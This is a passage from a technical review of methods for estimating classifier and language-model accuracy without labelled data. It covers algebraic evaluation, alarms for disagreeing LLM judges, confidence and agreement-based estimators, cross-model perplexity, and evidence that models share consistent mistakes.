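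A fourth model can reveal that the formula's assumptions are false. Suppose model D is 60% accurate on the ordinary 90% of emails and makes the same mistakes as the other models on the rest. The engineer can now estimate A's accuracy in three ways, getting 90% with B and C, 89% with B and D, and 87% with C and D. If the assumptions held, these estimates would match in a large enough sample. The mismatch doesn't show whether the models share mistakes or correct answers, because both produce the same agreement rates. If all four models were equally accurate on the ordinary emails, the estimates would match even though the assumptions were false.

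Parisi and colleagues study a deliberate version of this problem, in which a "cartel" of classifiers tries to predict the same false answer. The cartel adds a second pattern to the covariance matrix, which then has rank two. Their method of combining answers tolerates a small cartel, but if the cartel were large enough, their assumption that most models are better than chance would lead to the wrong conclusion.

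The engineer has particular reason to worry about shared mistakes, because three undocumented classifiers may have the same base model or training data. Having different names on Hugging Face is not evidence that they are independent. Researchers can measure how strongly language models' errors are correlated by testing the models on questions with known answers, but not from agreement rates alone.

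### Algebraic evaluation

Corrada-Emmanuel's algebraic evaluation concerns only the items on the test, not future ones. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) treats the case of three models and two possible answers. The models' answers to an item can form eight patterns, such as "complaint, other, complaint", and the engineer can count how often each occurs. The seven unknowns are the share of complaints and each model's accuracy on each of the two classes. If the models' errors are exactly uncorrelated on the test, the eight counts generally leave only two solutions, the true one and its mirror image, in which the two classes are swapped.

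He tested the method on US census records, using small neural networks to predict whether a person had a job. He trained the networks on different records and features to make their errors nearly independent. This table is based on three of the networks' answers in one test of 20,000 records, with percentages calculated from his published counts.

| Network | True accuracy | Algebraic estimate | Estimate from majority vote |
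|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 69.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 71.6% | 79.6% |

The algebraic estimates are within a percentage point of the true values, while the majority vote's estimates for two of the networks are about nine points too high. This is good evidence that the algebraic method works when its assumption nearly holds. However, someone examining three undocumented models can't arrange for them to have different training data.

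Sometimes the algebra shows that the assumption of independent errors is false. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data*, lists four signs of this: the equations have no solution, or the solution contains complex numbers, accuracies outside the range from 0 to 1, or irrational numbers. He acknowledges that the last sign has little practical value. Even independent errors will usually be slightly correlated by chance on a finite test, which is enough to make the estimates irrational.

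The other signs can miss serious errors. In his tests on 1,000 items, 400 of which belonged to the first class, one set of correlated classifiers produced an imaginary number. Another produced an estimate of 211, a possible value but about half the true one. Small correlations distort the estimates most when a classifier is close to guessing.

### Alarms that use only counts

Corrada-Emmanuel's alarms do not assume that the models' errors are independent. They check every set of scores consistent with the observed answers, and go off only if no set meets a required standard.

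For a single judge, the possible evaluations can be counted. Each evaluation specifies how many questions have "a" as the correct answer, how many of those the judge got right, and how many of the "b" questions it got right. If a judge answers ten questions, with "a" four times and "b" six times, then between zero and four of its "a" answers are right, and between zero and six of its "b" answers. That leaves 5 × 7 = 35 possible evaluations, compared with 286 before anyone sees the answers. For example, the answers rule out an evaluation with seven "a" questions in which the judge is right on three of those and on one "b" question. The judge's other five "b" answers would be wrong, which would make eight "a" questions, not seven. The remaining 35 still include a perfect score and a score of zero.

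Two judges' grades can rule out more than one judge's can. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024), three language models graded 281 arithmetic answers from a fourth, Google's PaLM 2. Each judge was required to be more than 50% accurate on both the correct and the incorrect answers. Mistral Large marked 27 answers incorrect and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234, so they could not both have met this standard.

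- For Mistral to catch more than half of the incorrect answers, there can be at most 53 of them.
- For GPT-4 Turbo to pass more than half of the correct answers, there can be at most 93 of those, and so at least 188 incorrect ones.

They can't both be true, so at least one grader fails the standard whatever the correct grades are. Both failed: Mistral caught only 11% of the incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo marked only 48% of the correct ones as correct. The alarm did not show which grader was at fault. It also did not go off for Mistral and the third grader, Claude Haiku, because their counts were consistent with there being about 30 incorrect answers, when there were actually 237.

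The same counting limits how accurate any two judges can both be. If both have an accuracy above t on a label that is correct for n items, each must have used that label more than t × n times. The limit is therefore the smaller of the two judges' counts for each label, summed over all labels and divided by the number of items. The judges cannot both exceed this limit on every label. For Mistral and GPT-4 Turbo, it is (27 + 47)/281, or about 26%.

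### The MT-Bench demonstration

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies the idea to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two chatbot answers or declare a tie. The two judges were GPT-4 and the combined vote of the benchmark's authors. One judge answered "a" 5 times, "b" 10 times and "tie" 10 times. The other answered "a" 4 times, "b" 18 times and "tie" 3 times. The paper concludes that the judges can't both be more than 50% accurate on all three labels. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same comparisons and lowers the figure to 46%.

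The counts don't support either conclusion. The limit above is (4 + 10 + 3)/25 = 68%, and the following set of correct answers is consistent with all 25 pairs of votes and puts both judges' accuracy well above 50%.

| First judge | Second judge | Comparisons | Possible correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a |
| a | b | 2 | a |
| tie | a | 1 | a |
| b | b | 10 | b |
| tie | b | 6 | b for five, tie for one |
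| tie | tie | 3 | tie |

With these answers, the first judge is right on 5 of 6 "a" items, 10 of 15 "b" items and all 4 ties. The second is right on 4 of 6 "a" items, all 15 "b" items and 3 of 4 ties. Each judge's lowest accuracy on any label is two thirds, so a correct alarm would go off if set at 70% but not if set at 50%.

When Corrada-Emmanuel compared the two judges with a vote of human experts, each fell below 50% accuracy on at least one label. One was right on 25% of the "a" items, and the other on 14% of the ties. The demonstration's conclusion was therefore true, but its evidence could not prove it. This example is flawed, but the logic of the alarm is sound, and the arithmetic graders illustrate it correctly.

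### What an alarm cannot detect

Judges can be inaccurate without triggering the alarm. If two judges have the same count for each label, those counts allow both to be 100% accurate, so an alarm based on them can't go off. Comparing their answers item by item helps if they disagree. For example, two judges who each answer "a" on half of the items but never agree can't both be more than 50% accurate overall. But if both give the same wrong answer to an item, their answers alone can't reveal the error.

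An alarm also can't identify the cause of a failure or show that the questions have correct answers. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that an examiner can add a proposed answer key as one more judge. If the alarm then goes off, the key itself may be wrong.

Complete agreement is the worst case for every method in this section. If the engineer's three classifiers gave identical answers to all 10,000 emails, no alarm could go off, and the three-model formula would give an accuracy of either 100% or 0%. Three copies of the same file would produce this result, whatever their true accuracy. Retraining one model from different random starts would produce some disagreement, but the resulting models could still share every mistake that comes from their common training data.

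## Experiments on classifiers with the labels hidden

To test a method for estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels, a researcher can hide the labels of a test set, apply the method, and then use the labels to check the estimate. The usual measure is the average estimation error, the distance in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy. An estimate of 80% for a classifier that is 74% accurate is off by six points. These experiments measure how large each method's errors are on the shifts that researchers have tried, but they can't overcome the limit set by the identifiability theorem.

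Most of the classifiers sort images. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet has a thousand classes. Researchers make target data by adding blur, noise or fog to these images, or by collecting new photographs in the same way as the originals. The WILDS collection contains shifts that occur in real use, in satellite images, tissue samples, product reviews and online comments. BREEDS keeps the same broad classes but tests the classifier on kinds of animal or object that were missing from training, such as other breeds of dog.

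### Average confidence

The simplest method estimates the classifier's accuracy as its average confidence on the target inputs, which is right only if the classifier is well calibrated on those inputs. It requires one run of the classifier per input and no other data.

Garg and colleagues found that average confidence was off by 18 points on newly collected ImageNet photographs and by 34 on satellite images. They then divided the classifier's raw scores by a constant chosen to make its confidence fit labelled source data. This method, called temperature scaling, reduced the errors to 6 and 13 points. For text classifiers, which are more like the engineer's, it reduced the error from 8 points to 2 on Amazon reviews and from 17 to 11 on online comments.

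Choosing the constant requires labelled source data, so for an undocumented model the larger errors are the relevant ones.

### A threshold from labelled examples

Two other methods use labelled source data to correct the confidence. Difference of confidences starts with the source error and adds the drop in average confidence from source to target. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), described earlier, sets a confidence threshold on labelled source data and counts the target examples below it.

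Suppose a classifier's confidences on ten labelled source emails are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.58, and it is wrong on two of them. Two emails fall below a threshold of 0.70, which matches the 20% error rate. They don't have to be the two the classifier got wrong, because Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) matches only the counts.

On ten unlabelled target emails, the classifier's confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.79, 0.76, 0.69, 0.64, 0.61 and 0.55. Four are below 0.70, so ATC estimates an error of 40%. The average confidence is 77.5%, which implies an error of 22.5%. The average was 83.8% on the source emails, so difference of confidences adds the 6.3-point drop to the source error of 20% and estimates 26.3%. The three estimates range from 22.5% to 40%, and nothing in the unlabelled emails shows which is closest to the true error.

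In Garg and colleagues' experiments, ATC did best. With a calibrated classifier, it was off by about 1 point on the new ImageNet photographs, 3 on satellite images, 2 on Amazon reviews and 7 on online comments. (The paper's text gives a range of 0.4 to 5.8 points outside BREEDS, but the result for online comments is above that range.) On BREEDS, which has new kinds of animal and object, ATC still beat the alternatives but was off by between 7 and 18 points.

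Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC works in a simplified case, where one feature of the input always determines the label and another is an unreliable clue that the classifier has learned to use. The threshold stays correct if only the clue's reliability changes, but ATC overestimates accuracy if clear-cut examples also become rarer.

### Disagreement between two training runs

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that two networks trained on the same dataset disagree on unlabelled data nearly as often as each is wrong. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard way to train a neural network.) If two such email classifiers disagree on 12% of new emails, the estimated error of each is 12%.

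They show that this follows if the networks are well calibrated as a group. Suppose the email classifier is trained many times from different random starts, and a share q of the resulting classifiers label a given email "complaint". The group is calibrated if, among all the emails with the same q, a share q really are complaints.

Two classifiers picked at random from the group disagree on such an email with probability 2q(1 − q). A single classifier misses a real complaint with probability q(1 − q) and flags an ordinary email with probability (1 − q)q. Its total probability of error is therefore also 2q(1 − q), so the expected error equals the expected disagreement when both are averaged over all emails.

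For example, if 80% of the classifiers call certain emails complaints and 80% of those emails are complaints, disagreement and error are both 32%. If only 60% of the emails are complaints, disagreement is still 32%, but error is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the result depends on this calibration. They found that calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on data from the source distribution, and also under distribution shift. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the classifier is doing badly, which is when the examiner most needs it. They acknowledge that Jiang and colleagues qualified their claims about shift, but warn of "circular arguments". An examiner needs correct labels to check the calibration, and could use those labels to count the mistakes directly.

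The experiments support the objection. Garg and colleagues found that error estimates based on disagreement between two runs were off by 5 to 7 points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but by 18 on Amazon reviews and 17 on online comments. Uncalibrated average confidence did better on the reviews and about as well on the comments. Both runs of each text classifier started from the same pretrained language model, so they may have shared more mistakes.

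Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, try to reduce these shared mistakes:

1. Train several new classifiers on the original training data.
2. Flag the target inputs on which most of them disagree with the classifier under examination.
3. Give each flagged input a label different from that classifier's answer, and train new classifiers with these inputs added.
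4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The share of inputs flagged at the end is the estimated error.

The added examples make the new classifiers less likely to repeat the original one's mistakes. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, this cut the estimation error by at least 70% compared with existing methods. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the new classifiers are mostly right where the original is right, and are either right or give varied answers where it is wrong. But checking these conditions on the target also requires the correct labels.

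Both approaches require the original training set, so the engineer can't use either. The simple version also doubles the amount of training, and Chen and colleagues' version adds several rounds. Two unrelated downloaded models can't substitute for two models trained on the same data.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use a collection of models instead of a pair. They build on an earlier finding that, for many shifts, models' source and target accuracies lie close to a straight line on a suitable scale. They found that the agreement rates between pairs of neural networks often lie on nearly the same line. An examiner can measure agreement without target labels, and so can use the agreement line to estimate the accuracy line.

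The scale is the probit scale, which converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The simpler of their two methods then works as follows:

1. Measure the agreement rate of each pair of models on the source and on the target.
2. Convert the rates to the probit scale, and fit a straight line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
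3. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source data, and use the line to convert it to an estimated target accuracy.

For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model with 95% source accuracy is at 1.645 on the probit scale, so its predicted target accuracy is 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205 on that scale, or 88.6%. The line through the models' true accuracies gives 87.9%. A more accurate version of the method also uses each model's agreement with the others on the target, and needs at least three models.

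On eight shifts where the linear pattern held, the more accurate version was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points. Two of the eight errors exceeded the 2 points that Baek and colleagues give as the maximum for such cases. The pattern did not hold on tissue samples from different hospitals or on iWildCam, and the errors there were about 5 points.

An examiner can sometimes tell without labels that the method has failed. On the tissue samples and wildlife photographs, the agreement rates were also scattered instead of lying on a line. However, this check relies on a pattern that researchers have observed but not proved. Under the label swap from the earlier proof, the agreement rates would still lie on a perfect line, but the estimates would be completely wrong. The two lines also seem to match only for neural networks. For other kinds of classifier, the agreement rates can lie on a different line from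 the accuracies.

Baek and colleagues used at least 50 models for each shift, but copies of a single model saved during its training also worked. Estimates from these copies had errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on new ImageNet photographs. Saving copies takes far less computation than training many models, but someone who downloads a finished classifier rarely gets the earlier copies.

### When the predicted class proportions are wrong

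Suppose the classifier labels 10% of the emails as complaints when 40% are. At least 30% of the emails must be complaints it missed, so its error is at least 30%. But if its confidence is 95% on every email, the error estimated from average confidence is only 5%.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. A pseudo-label is the classifier's own answer, treated as if it were correct. Pseudo-label shift is the gap between the class proportions of the pseudo-labels and those of the true labels. In this case it is 30%. The shift can't exceed the true error, because a correct answer adds one to the same class in both sets of labels, so only mistakes can make the proportions differ.

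Average confidence makes a classifier look accurate if it confidently puts almost everything in one class, whether or not its answers are right. The method compares the classifier's probabilities with the classifier's own answers, which are by definition the labels closest to those probabilities. ATC has the same weakness if the classifier remains confident in its wrong answers. Agreement between two training runs can also be misleading, because the runs will agree if both favour the same class. Average confidence can also overstate the error, since an underconfident classifier can be right every time and still appear to make mistakes.

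Optimal transport estimates compare the probabilities with a different set of labels, one that has the class proportions of the source data:

1. Run the classifier on n target inputs and record its probabilities.
2. Make a list of n labels in the same proportions as the source classes.
3. Pair each output with one label. The cost of a pair is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label.
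4. Find the pairing with the lowest total cost. The average cost is the estimated error.

For example, suppose half of the source emails were complaints. On ten new emails, the classifier gives a 90% probability of complaint to two and 10% to the other eight. Average confidence implies an error of 10%. Optimal transport has five complaint labels to assign. Two go to the emails that look like complaints, adding 0.1 each to the total, and three must go to emails that don't, adding 0.9 each. The five "other" labels add 0.1 each. The total is 3.4, so the estimated error is 34%. If half the new emails are complaints, the true error is at least 30%, so the optimal transport estimate is much closer than the one from average confidence.

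But if complaints have become rarer, the classifier might be right on all ten emails, and the 34% estimate would be a false alarm. Optimal transport assumes no label shift, so after a product recall the engineer would need to adjust the list of labels or expect a bad estimate.

Zang and colleagues tested the method on radar echoes from ships, buoys and a simulated target off the Chinese coast. The 71 hourly recordings covered different sea conditions. They trained each of eight detectors on one recording and estimated the detector's error on the other 70. The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points. Each band of true error has equal weight, so the recordings on which a detector did badly count as much as the many on which it did well.

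| Method | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 | 38.3 |
| ATC | 27.1 | 31.8 |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 | 9.5 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The last method sets a threshold on labelled source data, as ATC does, and counts the pairs whose transport cost exceeds it. The improvement over confidence is very large, but Zang and colleagues assume that the class proportions hardly vary between recordings, a condition that suits optimal transport. Their experiment is good evidence for optimal transport in this setting, but they didn't test whether their method improves on confidence optimal transport (COT), an earlier estimator that uses essentially the same distance.

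### Confidence combined with dispersity

Dispersity measures how evenly a classifier spreads its answers across the classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 scores based on confidence, dispersity or both. The nuclear norm performed best overall. To calculate it, the examiner puts the classifier's probabilities in a table with one row per input and one column per class, adds up the table's singular values (which measure its size in different directions), and divides the total by the largest total possible.

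With two classes, a classifier that is certain of every answer and predicts each class half the time scores 1. If it is certain that every input belongs to the same class, it scores 0.71, although its average confidence is still 100%. If it gives each class a 50% probability on every input, it scores 0.5.

To convert the nuclear norm into an estimate of accuracy, Deng and colleagues fitted a line through many labelled test sets, such as ImageNet photographs with different kinds of blur and noise. Across four groups of image tests, the nuclear norm explained 98% of the variation in a classifier's accuracy, compared with 89% for ATC and 86% for average confidence. Some real-world test sets also fell close to the line fitted to artificial ones.

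The nuclear norm can also rank several classifiers on one unlabelled dataset, without a fitted line. Its rank correlation with true accuracy averaged 0.88, against 0.76 for ATC, on a scale from −1 for reversed orderings to 1 for identical ones. On tissue samples from unfamiliar hospitals, the nuclear norm scored 0.77 and ATC 0.11.

Scores that reward even use of the classes do worse when the true classes are very uneven. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. Average confidence was less affected. If 10% of the company's emails are complaints, complaints are only 11% as common as other emails.

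### Projection Norm

Projection Norm measures changes in weights instead of outputs. The examiner labels the target inputs with the classifier's own answers, trains a second model on them, and measures the distance between the two models' weights. A large distance suggests a high error. Baek and colleagues repeated a CIFAR-10 test of the method across many kinds of image corruption. The distance had a rank correlation of 0.98 with true accuracy, compared with 0.995 for their own method.

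A distance between weights has no natural units, so the examiner needs labelled test sets to convert it to an error rate. The examiner also needs the base model, or something similar, as the starting point for the second model, because a copy of the finished classifier already produces the labels it would be trained on and would have little to learn. Zang and colleagues point out that the method requires new training for every batch of target data and is sensitive to how that training goes.

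Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared Projection Norm with other estimators on 18 combinations of image data and shift. Projection Norm's estimates were off by 10.5 points on average, and by 22 on satellite images.

### Newer estimators

Researchers have recently tried to learn which answers are wrong, or to use knowledge from another model. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, August 2025) estimates accuracy from the classifier's raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities. It places reference points called anchors among the scores of labelled source examples. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated chance that an answer with nearby scores is correct, and training on the labelled examples sets the anchor's position, strength and reach. The estimated accuracy is the average of these chances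 over the target inputs.

On the image, text and graph datasets tested, ALSA's advantage was that it avoided very large errors. It was never off by more than 8 points on average on any dataset, while average confidence, ATC and COT were each off by more than 11 points on at least one. On photographs of office objects from three different sources, ALSA was off by 8 points and ATC by 42. ATC did better on newly collected ImageNet photographs, where it was off by 0.8 points and ALSA by 3.2.

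*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, October 2025) tests whether a method can rank domains (places or topics) by how well a text classifier would do on them, which is easier than estimating its accuracy. The researchers gave language models examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers from one domain and asked them to predict its mistakes in others. The table gives the average rank correlation with true accuracy.

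| Error predictor | Offensive tweets, 15 US cities | Amazon reviews, 15 product types |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Simple linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Rammouz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the spread of the true accuracies. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.8 points across the cities but only 1.5 across the product types, so small estimation errors could easily change the order of the product types. When the researchers artificially widened the gaps in accuracy, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8. The language models were small by current standards, and stronger ones might do better. But the best predictor for the tweets was useless for the reviews, and an examiner without labels could not have known this.

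Li and colleagues' own method, FRAP, appeared in June 2026 and uses an outside model trained on a much broader range of data. In their experiments this is CLIP or SigLIP, which can both match images to written descriptions. FRAP rescales the outside model's probabilities to resemble the classifier's, then averages the two, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. It scores each of the classifier's answers by how well the answer fits this average. It then sets a threshold on labelled source data, as ATC does, and counts the target inputs that score below it.

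With CLIP as the outside model, FRAP was off by an average of 6.5 points across the 18 tests, the lowest error in the main comparison. COT with a threshold was next at 6.7. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's probabilities with random ones, FRAP's error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than ATC's. Much of FRAP's performance therefore comes from the classifier's own outputs and the threshold, and the threshold requires labelled source data.

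### What works on one undocumented model

The averages in this table come from Li and colleagues' 18 tests, which included networks at different stages of training.

| Method | Average error (points) | What it needs besides the model and target inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | Nothing |
| Outside model's answers, treated as correct | 10.3 with CLIP, 9.2 with SigLIP | An outside model |
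| COT | 7.7 | Class proportions |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 | Labelled source data |
| ATC | 8.5 | Labelled source data |
| COT with a threshold | 6.7 | Labelled source data |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | Labelled source data and an outside model |
| Projection Norm | 10.5 | A starting model and labelled test sets |
| Disagreement between two runs | 14.9 | The original training set |

The small differences between these averages do not reliably predict which method will do best on new data. On shifts from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues found that average confidence was off by 2 points and ATC by 10 to 14. Garg and colleagues, using a different network, found that average confidence was off by 15 to 21 points and ATC by 2 to 5.

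The engineer can use the first two methods immediately. Average confidence takes almost no effort to compute, but without calibration its estimates were off by 8 to 44 points in Garg and colleagues' tests, depending on the data. For the outside model, the engineer could, for example, have a large language model label the emails and measure how often the classifier disagrees with it. If the language model is wrong on 5% of the emails, the disagreement rate is within five points of the classifier's true error, but the engineer would still need some reason to believe the 5% figure.

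The engineer can also use COT if they know the class proportions from another source. If refund records showed that 30% of the company's emails are complaints, the engineer could use a list with 30% complaint labels, without any source data. Since the classifier labelled 41% of the emails as complaints, it would also have to be wrong on at least 11% of the emails. The nuclear norm needs no source data either, but on its own it can only be used as a sign that the classifier is doing better or worse than before, or to help choose between several classifiers.

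With labelled emails from March, the engineer could use the threshold methods and ALSA to estimate April's accuracy. As with the label-shift correction, these emails would replace the missing source data. The relation between confidence and mistakes would then have to stay the same only from March to April. But labelling a few hundred April emails would give a more accurate figure than a typical estimate from any method in the table.

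## Experiments on language models with the answers hidden

Suppose the engineer's company also wants a language model to answer customers' questions. The engineer downloads an undocumented one and wants to know how often its answers will be wrong. Many of the methods described so far need a fixed list of classes, but a question such as "How long do I have to return a coat?" has no fixed list of possible answers.

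Free text also makes agreement harder to measure. "Two weeks" and "14 days" are the same answer, but a program that compares the words would count them as different. Researchers often treat two answers as the same if a language model judges that each implies the other. Confidence is harder to measure too, because a model can spread its probability over many wordings of one answer, and a hosted service may not return probabilities at all. The model's training data may include the public questions that researchers use to test these methods.

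An examiner might want to flag individual wrong answers, estimate the share of answers that are wrong, or rank several models. A method can do one of these well and another badly. For example, a score that is 30 points too high for every model ranks them perfectly but gives a useless error rate.

### Signals from the model's own output

The signals that take the least compute use the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer. Perplexity combines these into one number. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the perplexity is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. For an answer with T tokens, the square root becomes the T-th root. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. It is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99% and the other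 1%. Another signal, P(True), is the probability that a model gives to "yes" when prompted to judge whether an answer is correct.

Self-consistency requires only text. The examiner asks the same question many times, or in different words, and measures how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy is a version that groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten answers mean "two weeks" and three mean "30 days", the entropy is 0.61. If all ten mean the same thing, it is zero.

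### A second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model, the verifier, to check the first model's answers. Their main score, cross-model perplexity (CMP), is the perplexity of the first model's answer under the verifier's probabilities:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) × sum over t of log p_v(token t)),

where p_v(token t) is the probability that the verifier gives to token t after reading the question and the earlier tokens. If the two tokens above have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 under the verifier, CMP is 10, although the first model's own perplexity was only 1.7. Cross-model entropy (CME) is the average entropy of the verifier's predictions at the same positions. CMP is high when the verifier finds these particular words unlikely, and CME is high when it has no clear expectation.

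The examiner computes both scores with one forward pass of the verifier per answer. This requires the verifier's token probabilities but only the text of the first model's answers, so the method also works when the first model is hosted.

Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to eight billion weights. The questions came from MMLU (multiple choice on academic subjects), TriviaQA (general knowledge, with or without a passage to consult) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems with written working). The table covers pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five points. It gives the AUC, here the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random right one.

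| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) from the verifier | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| CME | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Verifier's own answer differs | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

CMP did worse on all four tests than having the verifier answer the question itself and checking whether the two answers match. But CMP needs less computation, because the verifier doesn't have to write anything. That matters for a service with millions of queries, but not for an engineer who wants to check a few hundred answers.

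CMP improved on the first model's own entropy in some tests. Across all pairs, its average AUC was 0.73 against 0.60 on MMLU and 0.62 against 0.58 on GSM8K. On TriviaQA without a passage, the first model's own entropy was slightly better, at 0.78 against 0.75.

The verifier doesn't always have to be much more accurate than the first model. On MMLU, the accuracy gap made no clear difference to CMP. On TriviaQA, a more accurate verifier helped, and one pair with nearly equal accuracy had an AUC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that the two models share. They did not test a verifier weaker than the model it was checking, so their results are little help to someone examining a model stronger than any available verifier.

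A CMP score, like the distance in Projection Norm, has no natural units, so the examiner needs some labelled answers to convert it to an error rate.

### Answers that are consistent but wrong

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The participants asked a model each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59.

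The full GPT-4.1 was more consistent on GPQA than its smaller versions, but no more accurate than the mid-sized one. On average, 89% of its answers to a question agreed, yet its most common answer was right only 48% of the time. Using self-agreement to estimate accuracy would have given a figure 41 percentage points too high. Even when at least 80% of the answers agreed, the most common one was wrong 48% of the time.

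This problem may be worse in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. In model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as size increased, while other errors became much rarer. Semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent errors with an AUC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The low AUC follows almost from the definition, because semantic entropy is zero when all the samples have the same meaning.

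Newer models show the same pattern. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 200 questions from each of four financial datasets. They changed each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each:

- reordering the options, relabelling them, or rewording the wrong ones
- paraphrasing the question or translating it
- adding true context or irrelevant text
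- swapping symmetric conditions or negating the question
- asking for different styles of reasoning.

The experiments produced 23,170 observations, each comparing a model's original answer with its answers to one set of variants. An answer counted as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 means all the answers were identical.

The original answer was wrong in 8.7% of observations and both wrong and consistent in 5.2%, so 60% of the errors were consistent. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A stricter threshold hardly helped, since 5.05% of observations were wrong with perfect consistency.

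| Dataset | Wrong answers | Consistent and wrong | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level 1 (investment exam) | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA Level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT (market analysis exam) | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA (calculations from financial tables) | 327 | 271 | 83% |

FinQA, the only dataset without multiple-choice options, had the highest share. Negation is an odd test to include because it changes the correct answer, so a model that repeats its answer must be wrong at least once. But no single kind of change accounts for the result.

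Consistent answers were still wrong less often. Zhang and colleagues' counts imply that 5.8% of them were wrong, compared with 34% of inconsistent answers. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate by about a third.

The share of consistent answers, 89.7%, was also close to the true accuracy of 91.3%. This was luck, because the 1,577 answers that were right but inconsistent nearly cancelled out the 1,213 that were consistent but wrong. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, the same calculation would have given an accuracy of 77% when the true accuracy was 48%.

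### Mistakes that different models share

A second model is most useful if its mistakes differ from the first one's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, whose questions have more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

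Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

These figures overstate how much the models have in common. A question may have one wrong option that would tempt almost anyone, so two unrelated models would often both choose it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for this by using other models' answers to measure how tempting each wrong option is. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, including GSM8K, pairs still shared more wrong answers than expected. The correction doesn't fully account for differences in question difficulty, which would also make models fail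 together.

More capable models seem to share more mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure called CAPA:

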